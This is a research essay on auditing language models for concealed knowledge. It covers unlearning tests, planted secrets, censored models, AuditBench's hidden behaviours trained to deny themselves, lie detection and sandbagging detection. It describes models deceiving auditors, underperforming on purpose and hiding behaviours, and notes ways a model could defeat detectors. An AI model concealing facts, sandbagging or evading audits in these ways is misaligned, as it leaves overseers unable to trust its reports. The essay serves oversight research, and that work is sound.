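$$\frac{0.60 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.47$$

The model therefore recognizes about 47% of the facts but states only 2%. With 200 questions, the 60% score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true recognition rate is probably between about 38% and 56%. If the control score had been 50%, the same 60% would have suggested that the model recognized only a fifth of the facts.

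Partial knowledge could account for some of this. A model that can rule out two options on every question and then guesses would score 50%. If it does this whenever it doesn't know the exact answer, it must know the exact answer to at least 20% of the questions to reach 60%, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. Even on this cautious reading, the model holds about 40 of the 200 facts, so the claim of removal is false.

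The scores do not show what unlearning changed unless they are compared with the original model's. If the original model also scored 2% and 60%, unlearning changed nothing that these questions can detect. If it scored 70% and 62%, unlearning took away the ability to state the facts but barely affected recognition. The auditor should also read the 196 failures, since refusals, wrong names and meaningless text have different causes.

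### Non-disclosure and erasure

The developer could reply that the requirement was only *non-disclosure*, meaning that people who use the model can't get the fact out of it. *Erasure* would mean that the parameters no longer hold the fact. A chatbot that must not tell strangers where someone lives has to fail when strangers ask. It then doesn't matter whether some parameters still favour the right street, and failing open questions may be the right criterion. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not strictly require removal.

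This reply applies especially to refusal training. Fan and colleagues found that refusal-based methods generally appeared less effective than others when tested with multiple-choice questions. But one of them, IDK+AP, cut the share of written answers containing the hazardous knowledge from 70% to 7%. A developer who only wants to prevent disclosure could reasonably prefer it to a method with a better multiple-choice score, although it also harmed the model's other abilities.

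Showing that a model does not disclose a fact still takes more than one round of open questions. In the worked example, the 2% could mean that the model always states 4 of the 200 facts, or that it states each of the 200 once in 50 attempts on average. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being correct, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, though it would appear among many wrong ones.

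Recognition can disclose a secret when there are few possible answers. Someone who wants to know which of four illnesses a person has could ask the model to choose among them, and a model that scores 60% on such questions would reveal a lot. Recognition matters much less for a nine-digit account number, because there are a billion candidates. Even a model that wrongly accepted only 1% of them would accept ten million.

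The right test also depends on how people will use the model. For a retracted scientific claim, a verification question may matter more than an open one, because a user may ask whether the claim is true. As an earlier example showed, models can keep confirming an answer after training has replaced it. If a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can retrain the model, so a fact it fails to state in answer to open questions stays hidden only until someone does. Deeb and Roger also argue that resistance to determined questioning is hard to measure and easy to overestimate, because some attempts can succeed where others fail. They see this as a reason to aim for erasure even where non-disclosure would be enough.

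## Do audits by questioning find what a model conceals?

A developer who only needs a model never to state a fact can accept that the model still holds it. An auditor has more reason to worry, because the concealed fact can still guide what the model does. For example, one of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide the user's gender recommends the iron intake for women, but when a user asks "What is my gender?", it answers that it can't determine such things.

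An auditor who asks only about gender can't distinguish concealment from failed recall. Both can produce a refusal, an "I don't know" or a wrong answer, and so can a model that never had the fact. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, starts from the same problem with models that deliberately do badly on tests. Refusals with different causes can also be similar inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share one dominant direction in the activations, although each also has features of its own.

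### Three kinds of planted secret

Besides the gender models and the models that hint at a secret word, Cywiński and colleagues built a model that follows hidden instructions. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction, such as to answer as a telegram, encoded in what looks like random letters. The model obeys the instruction but won't reveal what the encoded text means.

The researchers first checked that the secrets affected other tasks. They asked the word models to hint at any word they liked, gave the instruction model new encoded instructions, and asked the gender models 400 two-option questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. All the altered models did far better than the unaltered models, and about as well as an unaltered model given the secret in its prompt.

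The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and then had to guess. It already knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word, one at the gender (so chance is 50%) and five at the instruction, where GPT-4 rated how close the best guess came to the truth on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results when the auditor's prompt asked for the secret directly:

| What the auditor saw besides the model's reply | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
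|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| A reply whose opening words the auditor supplied | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Text that the model wrote in the user's place | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| A reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 2% | 18 | 56% |
| A reply produced with random noise in the activations | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| The most useful reading of the activations | 4% | 52 | 87% |

The secrecy training covered the situation in which the assistant starts a reply to a suspicious question. Auditors can avoid that situation by supplying the opening words of the reply or by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Neither method needs access to the model's activations, but many commercial services don't let outsiders control the format of a conversation this closely.

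None of the methods in the table worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that fine-tuning strongly suppressed the English word. The success rate improved notably when they combined these methods with a request for the word in another language. This case therefore falls between withholding and failed recall. The researchers trained the model to keep a secret, but the training also made one word hard to produce, much as some unlearning methods do.

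In ordinary use, a single hint from the model let the auditor guess the secret word 42% of the time, compared with 1% after a direct question. Reading the model's activations while it gave hints raised the success rate to about 85%. The same readings added almost nothing after direct questions, because a model can refuse to reveal the word without computing it. Auditors should therefore probe the model during tasks that require the secret, as well as when it denies having one.

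Cywiński and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant evidence makes an auditor less accurate. They gave the auditor the hint together with readings from an unaltered model, which had no secret word. The auditor's success rate fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, depending on the type of reading. Extra evidence can therefore lead an auditor away from an answer that the conversation alone would have suggested.

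Every model in these tests had a secret, and the auditor always had to name one, so the scores don't measure how often an auditor would report a secret in a model that has none. Starting such a model's reply with words that presuppose a secret might well make it invent one, just as asking where nonexistent concepts originated led models to invent places for them.

### Facts that developers trained models to censor

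When researchers plant a secret in a model, they create the concealment themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues avoided this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by testing openly released Chinese models, which refuse to answer or answer falsely when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

They generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects, kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for the main test. To get a list of true facts, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. This gave more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

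Two results indicate that the censored models had the facts. First, the models sometimes stated them in ordinary answers. Across ten such answers to each question, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. Second, training a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to be honest about unrelated subjects raised its share of such facts from 26% to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model.

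The change in contradicted facts is better evidence of concealment than the change in stated ones. A model that writes more will mention more facts, whether or not it was hiding them before. But honesty training also reduced the share of facts the smaller model contradicted from 44% to 20%, and longer answers alone wouldn't explain that.

Telling the models to be honest helped only a little. It raised Qwen3-32B's score for accuracy and completeness from 43 to 52 out of 100. The smaller model's score rose only from 17 to 20, while its refusals rose from 18% to 35%. The best method for Qwen3-32B was to start the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, which raised its score to 66, compared with 94 for GPT-4.1 mini.

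Some "honesty elicitation" methods may work by disrupting concealment rather than by encouraging truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues propose this to explain why examples of ordinary chat also improved honesty, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. An auditor can use either effect, but success is little evidence of whether the model would be honest elsewhere.

The methods also worked on much larger models. Over ten answers, the 16 examples raised the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 stated from 26% to 92%. Having the model continue a plain text outside the chat format raised the share from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. Someone who only asked DeepSeek-R1 directly, even ten times, would have missed most of the facts it could state.

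### Asking a model whether it has just lied

Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false answers after the model had given them. In one method, they showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked it to judge the answer. In another, they let the model answer, then asked it whether that answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. They also trained a probe on unrelated statements. The table gives the share of answers that each method flagged as false.

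| Method | Qwen3-32B, false answers | Qwen3-32B, true answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, false answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer as another model's | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| Follow-up question about its own answer | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

A flag from Qwen3-32B raised the odds that an answer was false about tenfold when the model judged the answer as someone else's, but only threefold when it judged the answer as its own. Asking the model about a transcript is therefore much more informative than asking it to confess.

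The smaller model admitted a fault after 52% of its true answers and 21% of its false ones, so an admission was evidence that the answer was true. It cut the odds of a false answer to about 40% of their previous value. The margin of error for the true answers is large, at about nine points, but not large enough to remove the reversal. The wording of the question may have contributed to the reversal, because it asked about bias as well as accuracy, and a model trained on the official view of Tiananmen could count a truthful answer as biased.

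These rates probably flatter all the methods, because the researchers left out answers for which their measures of truthfulness disagreed.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

An auditor often has to find out whether a model has any hidden behaviour at all, which is a vaguer task than finding a secret word or a censored fact. To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

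The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models to avoid admitting it. Half of the models learned only from evasive replies, while the other half also learned from admissions marked as wrong, which made those models harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could converse with the model and use one additional tool. It ended each run by naming ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

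The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The most useful tools had another model write many varied prompts and then collect the replies. Success rose to 58% when those prompts were plain texts for the audited model to continue, 53% when they made it write the user's side, and 52% when they made it continue a prepared opening. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

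A model's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on models trained with documents and evasive replies, but in only 22% on models trained with demonstrations and penalties for admissions. For the models trained with demonstrations, no tool raised the success rate more than about two points above that of conversation alone, and most lowered it.

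Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. In one case, a reading of the activations pointed to programming-contest problems, which was close to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions by hardcoding the test cases, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another, summaries of test conversations described a model's rising enthusiasm, and the agent interpreted this as excessive agreement with the user.

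### False findings in AuditBench

Tools also led the agent to pursue behaviours that the models didn't have. Shifting a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty often made it admit to faults that nobody had planted, and the agent then spent its time on them. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22%, the worst result of any tool. These admissions are unsupported yeses created by the auditor's own method. They are especially misleading because they seem more credible coming from a method meant to make the model honest.

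The agent also did worse when it could read summaries of conversations from an automated test called Petri. In runs where it used the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as in runs without the tool. In half of the runs where it used them, it asked those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it otherwise hardly ever raised.

The success rates don't account for false findings, because a run with one right answer and nine wrong ones counts as a success. They also don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in an unaltered model. A list of ten behaviours that includes flattery will sometimes be right by luck, so a simple control would be to have the agent name ten without talking to any model.

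An answer scored as wrong may still be true of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had. They also found that an error in the training data had caused many of their first set of models to write imaginary replies from the user, which appeared in 20% of the sampled transcripts. They corrected the error, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who had reported the imaginary replies would have found a real fault but received no credit.

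### How far planted secrets resemble other concealment

The same method can give opposite results on planted and censored facts. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was the best way to extract all three secrets planted by Cywiński and colleagues. On the censored models, it lowered the honesty score, from 43 to 38 for Qwen3-32B, because the model usually then wrote another censored answer. A method's success rate on one kind of test model is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

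Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces that make a secret unusually easy to find. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that reading the activations worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. When they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, most of the method's advantage on direct questions disappeared. Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they suspect that secrets that arise gradually in training will be more spread out in the model and harder to find.

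Some AuditBench models may not be withholding anything when they deny a behaviour. Before the researchers trained the models to avoid admissions, all those that had learned their behaviour from documents often admitted it, but most of those that had learned from demonstrations did not do so reliably. The models trained on demonstrations may have learned to act without learning to describe what they do, like the models that respond to a trigger they can't name. The low success rates for this group could therefore reflect failed recall or partial knowledge as well as good concealment.

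Censored models are more like the models an auditor might encounter, but their developers presumably intended them to avoid these subjects. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, which favoured cases of partial concealment. None of the three studies tested a model that had come to conceal something without anyone intending it.

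### Using the fact in other tasks

If a fact affects what a model does elsewhere, the model must have that fact in some form. The model's answers to the two-option questions on topics such as iron intake revealed the user's gender, but an auditor would have to suspect that the hidden fact was gender before choosing such questions.

Similar leaks occur when a model is told to ignore what it knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models rate real items and invented counterparts while playing someone who knew nothing about them. For household chemicals, the models rated real items 0.29 points higher than their counterparts when the stored information was favourable, and 0.57 points lower when it was unfavourable. A general preference for real items can't explain differences in both directions. According to the study, the differences may still come partly from the form of the names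 rather than from stored knowledge.

This test can distinguish withholding from ignorance, but not from failed recall. A model that can't produce a name may still use stored information about what the name refers to, just as GPT-5 picked the right economic figures while claiming to guess. To show withholding, the auditor also needs evidence that the model could have stated the fact.

An auditor can test whether a model is able to state a fact by writing a neutral opening to its reply and letting the model continue. If the model then names the fact, it was able to produce it. The opening must not contain part of the answer, because supplying the first token also repairs failed recall. It would also help to try the same method on equally obscure facts that nobody had a reason to hide. If the method brings out the suspected fact much more often than the others, withholding is the more likely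 explanation. If it helps equally with all of them, it may only be improving recall.

### Scoring below chance

A person who has really forgotten something should do about as well as chance on a two-option test of it. Someone who scores far below chance must be recognizing the right answers to avoid them. Forensic psychologists use this test to detect feigned memory loss, although most people who feign don't score that low. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

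He told the models to underperform deliberately on 2,000 questions with ten options each, 500 in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 16%, above the 10% expected by chance. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, lowered its score by choosing the fifth or sixth option in 58% of cases, up from about 21%. Its accuracy even rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was the fifth option.

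The models that ignored the instruction could still avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, one scored between 2% and 12%, depending on the subject, and the other between 3% and 8%. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model can do badly on purpose without specifically avoiding the right answer.

Using ten options also makes it harder to detect a model that avoids right answers. A model that guesses on 50 such questions has a 0.5% chance of getting all of them wrong (0.9<sup>50</sup>), so even a model that avoids every right answer is only barely distinguishable from one that guesses. With two options, a guessing model would be about as unlikely to get 15 or fewer right out of 50, and a model that got all 50 wrong would clearly not be guessing.

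A low score can result from mistaken associations rather than withholding. A model that wrongly associates Obama's birth with Chicago will choose Chicago over Honolulu every time, so it can score below chance on a test made up of common misconceptions. Cacioli accepts that a below-chance score is compatible with deliberate avoidance but does not prove it.

He suggests looking for a shift in the positions a model chooses, which would have exposed Llama at once. This test requires a record of how the model normally answers, and a shift shows only that the model has changed how it answers, not that it has the fact. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up to his experiment, adds that a sufficiently capable model could imitate a normal pattern of positions as well as a normal score.

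### Reading recognition from the activations

Forensic psychologists test whether a suspect's body responds more strongly to the true detail than to plausible wrong ones. Dingeto looked for a similar difference inside models. He took questions that a model answered correctly and compared its activations at the end of the right option with those at the end of the wrong ones. He then used the average difference as a direction for scoring the options of new questions.

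He then told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. Scoring the options this way picked out the concealed answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% by chance. For a model trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared, the rate was 85%. After unlearning, the rate fell to the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer, though Dingeto doesn't claim that the facts were permanently gone.

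Dingeto's method tests whether a particular wrong answer hides a known fact by using the model's activations to measure how much more strongly it recognizes another option than the one it gave. In three altered models, the method ranked a concealed answer above an unknown one 72–89% of the time. Rankings based on the models' behaviour were right 65–86% of the time, and did slightly better than the activations in one of the three models. The method needs a copy of the model from before the alteration, and Dingeto notes that a model trained to hide its recognition could defeat it.

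His evidence distinguishes withholding from ignorance more clearly than it distinguishes withholding from failed recall. He counted a question as known if the model could choose the right option when it had no reason to hide the answer, so he didn't test facts that a model recognizes but can't state. Such a fact would probably produce the same strong response as a withheld one. Like any test that offers candidate answers, his also requires the right answer to be among them.

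## Can an auditor turn recognition into a stated fact?

If a model can confirm a name that it can't produce, an auditor can try to find the name by asking about every name on a list, or by asking yes/no questions that divide the list and keeping the part that fits each answer. Both methods work only if the list contains the right name and the model rarely says yes to a wrong one.

### Testing every name on a list

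Suppose the auditor has 10,000 names, exactly one of which is right. In the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of right names and 12% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model would probably accept the right name, but it would also accept about 1,200 wrong ones. If it accepted only 1% of wrong names, it would still accept about 100. To expect fewer than one false hit, the auditor needs a model that accepts fewer than one in 10,000 wrong names. To demonstrate such a rate, the auditor would have to test about 30,000 wrong names and find that the model accepts none of them.

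The test shortens the list from 10,000 names to about 1,200, with an 80% chance that the right one is still there. Whether this helps depends on the next step. A computer can insert 1,200 suspected trigger phrases into prompts and record whether the model misbehaves, but nobody can investigate 1,200 people. The remaining names are also likely to be the more plausible ones, so the model would probably falsely accept a higher share of wrong names in a second round of questions than in the first.

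The auditor can't learn much from the number of hits about whether the list contained the right name. Even without that name, the auditor would expect about 1,200 hits, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 30 in either direction.

### Narrowing the list

Halving 10,000 names until one remains takes 14 questions, since 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384. GPT 5.4's verdicts on the basketball scores were right 84% of the time, averaged over true and false scores. If each of the 14 answers is right that often, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

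$$0.84^{14} \approx 0.09$$

If one answer is wrong, the auditor discards the half of the names that includes the right one, and no later answer can restore it. To find the right name 90% of the time, the auditor would need each answer to be right more than 99% of the time.

Repeating questions works well if the errors are independent. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy per question to 97% and the chance of success to 64%, but takes 70 questions in total. Asking nine times raises the chance of success to 90% and takes 126 questions. The auditor can do better by keeping every name as a candidate and adjusting its probability after each answer, so that later answers can outweigh an early mistake. The information-theoretic minimum for reliable identification is about 36 well-chosen questions.

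But repeating a question doesn't remove errors caused by lasting false associations. If these cause half of the wrong answers, the model gets 8% of the questions wrong however often the auditor asks, and the chance of success can't rise above 31% (0.92<sup>14</sup>). Dividing the list in different ways, such as by country and by year of birth, helps more than repetition because one false association is less likely to affect every answer.

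The 84% may also be too optimistic, because it comes from questions that gave the complete score. A narrowing question might instead ask whether a band's name begins with a letter from A to M. A model that recognizes "Oasis" when it appears beside "the Boardwalk" may be unable to answer, because the question doesn't include the name.

Multiple choice avoids this problem. Calderon and colleagues found that when models failed to produce a name, they could often pick it out from four options. An auditor could divide the 10,000 names into groups of four and run a seven-round knockout competition. If the right name won each round 90% of the time, it would win overall 48% of the time. But the later rounds would be harder, because the remaining wrong names would be ones the model had already preferred to others.

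### Judging answers to unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that Stack Exchange users had left unanswered for *UQ*, so they needed a way to judge answers without an answer key. To choose a method, they tried several on very hard exam questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of these correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. Across the models they tested, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering.

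The two percentages are hard to compare, because a judge can score well on mostly wrong answers by rejecting nearly everything. In the main comparison of methods, only about 13% of the answers were right. Rejecting them all would have given 87% accuracy, slightly more than the best method achieved. The acceptance rates, which follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Nie and colleagues report, are more informative:

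| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | A yes multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 1.0 |
| o3, one check with a detailed prompt | 50% | 26% | 1.9 |
| o3, same check five times, all must agree | 14% | 6% | 2.4 |
| o3, three kinds of check in sequence | 34% | 11% | 3.0 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, same sequence, both must agree | 25% | 6% | 4.5 |

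The third row shows that repeating a check can add little. If o3's verdicts had been independent, about one in 800 wrong answers would have passed all five checks, but about one in 18 did. Requiring agreement made the judge stricter, but it removed right answers almost as fast as wrong ones. Using different checks and a second model helped more, though still only 40% of the accepted answers were right.

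The sequence of checks with o3 accepted at least one model's answer to 144 of the 500 unanswered questions. By September 2025, people had reviewed the answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10. The share of correct answers may be higher, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right. Ten answers to questions that had been open for years are a useful result, but human reviewers had to separate them from the wrong ones the checks had accepted.

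An auditor might ask the suspect model to propose candidate answers and then judge them. Nie and colleagues found that with simple prompts, models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. A sequence of checks with o3 largely removed this bias.

These results may not carry over to hidden names, because a judge can find the mistake in a proof by working through it but can't check a name that way. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish the gap for computational problems from the gap for facts. The models in *UQ* also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better.

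### Ranking the candidates

To cancel out a constant lean towards yes, an auditor can rank the candidates by how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", then investigate them from the top. The measure *K* from *Inside-Out*, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores above a wrong one, gives the average number of wrong names that will rank above the right one in a list of *N*:

$$(N-1)(1-K)$$

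A score that separates right names from wrong ones very well on a short list can be too weak for a long one. With 10,000 names and a *K* of 0.95, about 500 wrong names will rank above the right one. Reducing that number to ten takes a *K* of 0.999.

The auditor can also rank names by the probability that the model produces them, after correcting for how common each name is. Besides the correction described earlier, Rodriguez and colleagues tried one that needs less computation, which subtracts the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer when no question is given. They tested both on questions such as those asking for an example of a category. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 67% to 78% with the subtraction and to 81% with the earlier correction. Both corrections leave the model unchanged but require access to token probabilities.

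A ranking always has a name at the top, even when the right one is missing from the list. If the auditor has an unaltered version of the model, they can rank the same names with it as a control. A name that scores much higher in the suspect model than in the unaltered one is worth investigating, while a name that scores high in both is probably just plausible.

### Training a model to follow its own judgments

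In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez and colleagues also train models to produce the answers they judge to be right. They take two answers to the same prompt and call the one that the model judges more favourably *y*<sup>+</sup> and the other *y*<sup>−</sup>. With *s* for the corrected production score and σ for the function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, training minimizes

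$$-\log \sigma\,(s(y^+) - s(y^-))$$

This raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. The training also uses some answers the researchers had labelled right or wrong.

On categories that were not in the training data, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 81% to about 92%. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers reached 88%, so more than half of the gain may have come from the labels rather than from the model's own judgments. For Python programs, a larger Gemma model improved from 73% to 94%, compared with 85% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers scored fixed sets of answers and didn't show that the models' first answers improved. None of their tasks involved a hidden fact.

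Such training changes the parameters, so the result is no longer the model under audit. The auditor should train a copy and treat its answers as leads about the original. If the auditor trains the copy on candidate names for the secret itself, it will learn to produce whichever name the original preferred, whether or not it is correct, so its answer will add nothing to the ranking.

An auditor would learn more by training the copy on ordinary facts and then asking it the open question about the secret. If the copy gives a name that the auditor never supplied, the name may come from something the original encoded. The same training on an unaltered model would show whether the name is just a likely guess. If the copy still gives no name, that proves little, because the training may not carry over to facts that the original learned differently.

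### Where candidates can come from

The model's own likely answers are a poor source of correct ones. Sok and colleagues took the most likely first tokens of Llama-3.1's answer, up to a combined probability of 95%, and had the model complete an answer from each. Even when they used the answer key to choose among the results, they found a right answer to only about 41% of the questions the 8-billion-parameter model had gotten wrong, and 37% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

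Choosing the right start was also difficult. In the crossed-cue control, which had only two starts, picking the one the model continued more confidently gave between a third and two-thirds of the improvement that the right start alone gave. Searching over 36 first characters helped little, and a list of 10,000 names is far longer.

For public facts, an auditor can get candidate answers from another model. In about 35% of the basketball games that Davidson and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash stated the right score and GPT 5.4 did not. A smaller version of the same model is less useful, since GPT 5.4 mini rarely gave a right answer that GPT 5.4 had missed.

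Other models are unlikely to know a planted secret, so the auditor has to look for candidates in the fine-tuning data, the developer's instructions or records of odd conversations. These sources help most when they shorten the list before questioning starts. At a false-acceptance rate of 12%, a list of 20 candidates produces about two false hits, compared with 1,200 for a list of 10,000.

Outside evidence can also confirm a hit. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that checks a candidate answer by breaking the question into separate statements and searching the web for evidence on each. The checking model is told that it may use the explanation that came with the answer to choose search terms, but never as evidence. An auditor should treat a model's reasons for saying yes the same way. This kind of check could also catch the invented references that the judges in *UQ* often missed because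 they did not search the web.

Web evidence can show that Oasis played at the Boardwalk, but not that the model has encoded this fact. To show that it has, the auditor must also find that the model favours Oasis over equally plausible wrong bands.

### Secrets that no list covers

Names and dates suit these methods because the auditor can list the possibilities. A century has about 36,500 days, and the question "Was it before 1950?" splits them cleanly in two. The auditor has no such list for an unknown behaviour, which can be described in endless ways.

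A yes/no answer doesn't show an auditor that a description is close but too broad or too narrow. For example, one model built by Sheshadri and colleagues praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. If an auditor asks whether it flatters users, the model can reasonably say no, since it treats nearly all users normally, and the auditor may then stop asking about flattery. Almost any model would truthfully say yes to a broader question, such as whether it sometimes adapts its tone to the user. This limitation may be partly why the auditing agent in that study usually failed when it relied on conversation alone.

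Behaviours do have one advantage over names, because an auditor can test for a suspected behaviour without relying on the model's word. To check for favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, the auditor can submit the same essay many times, sometimes under an Anthropic researcher's name and sometimes under another name, and compare the praise. A yes from the model can help the auditor decide which experiments to run first, even if it is too weak to count as a finding. A hidden name that affects nothing else the model does cannot be tested this way, so the auditor has to confirm it from records outside the model.
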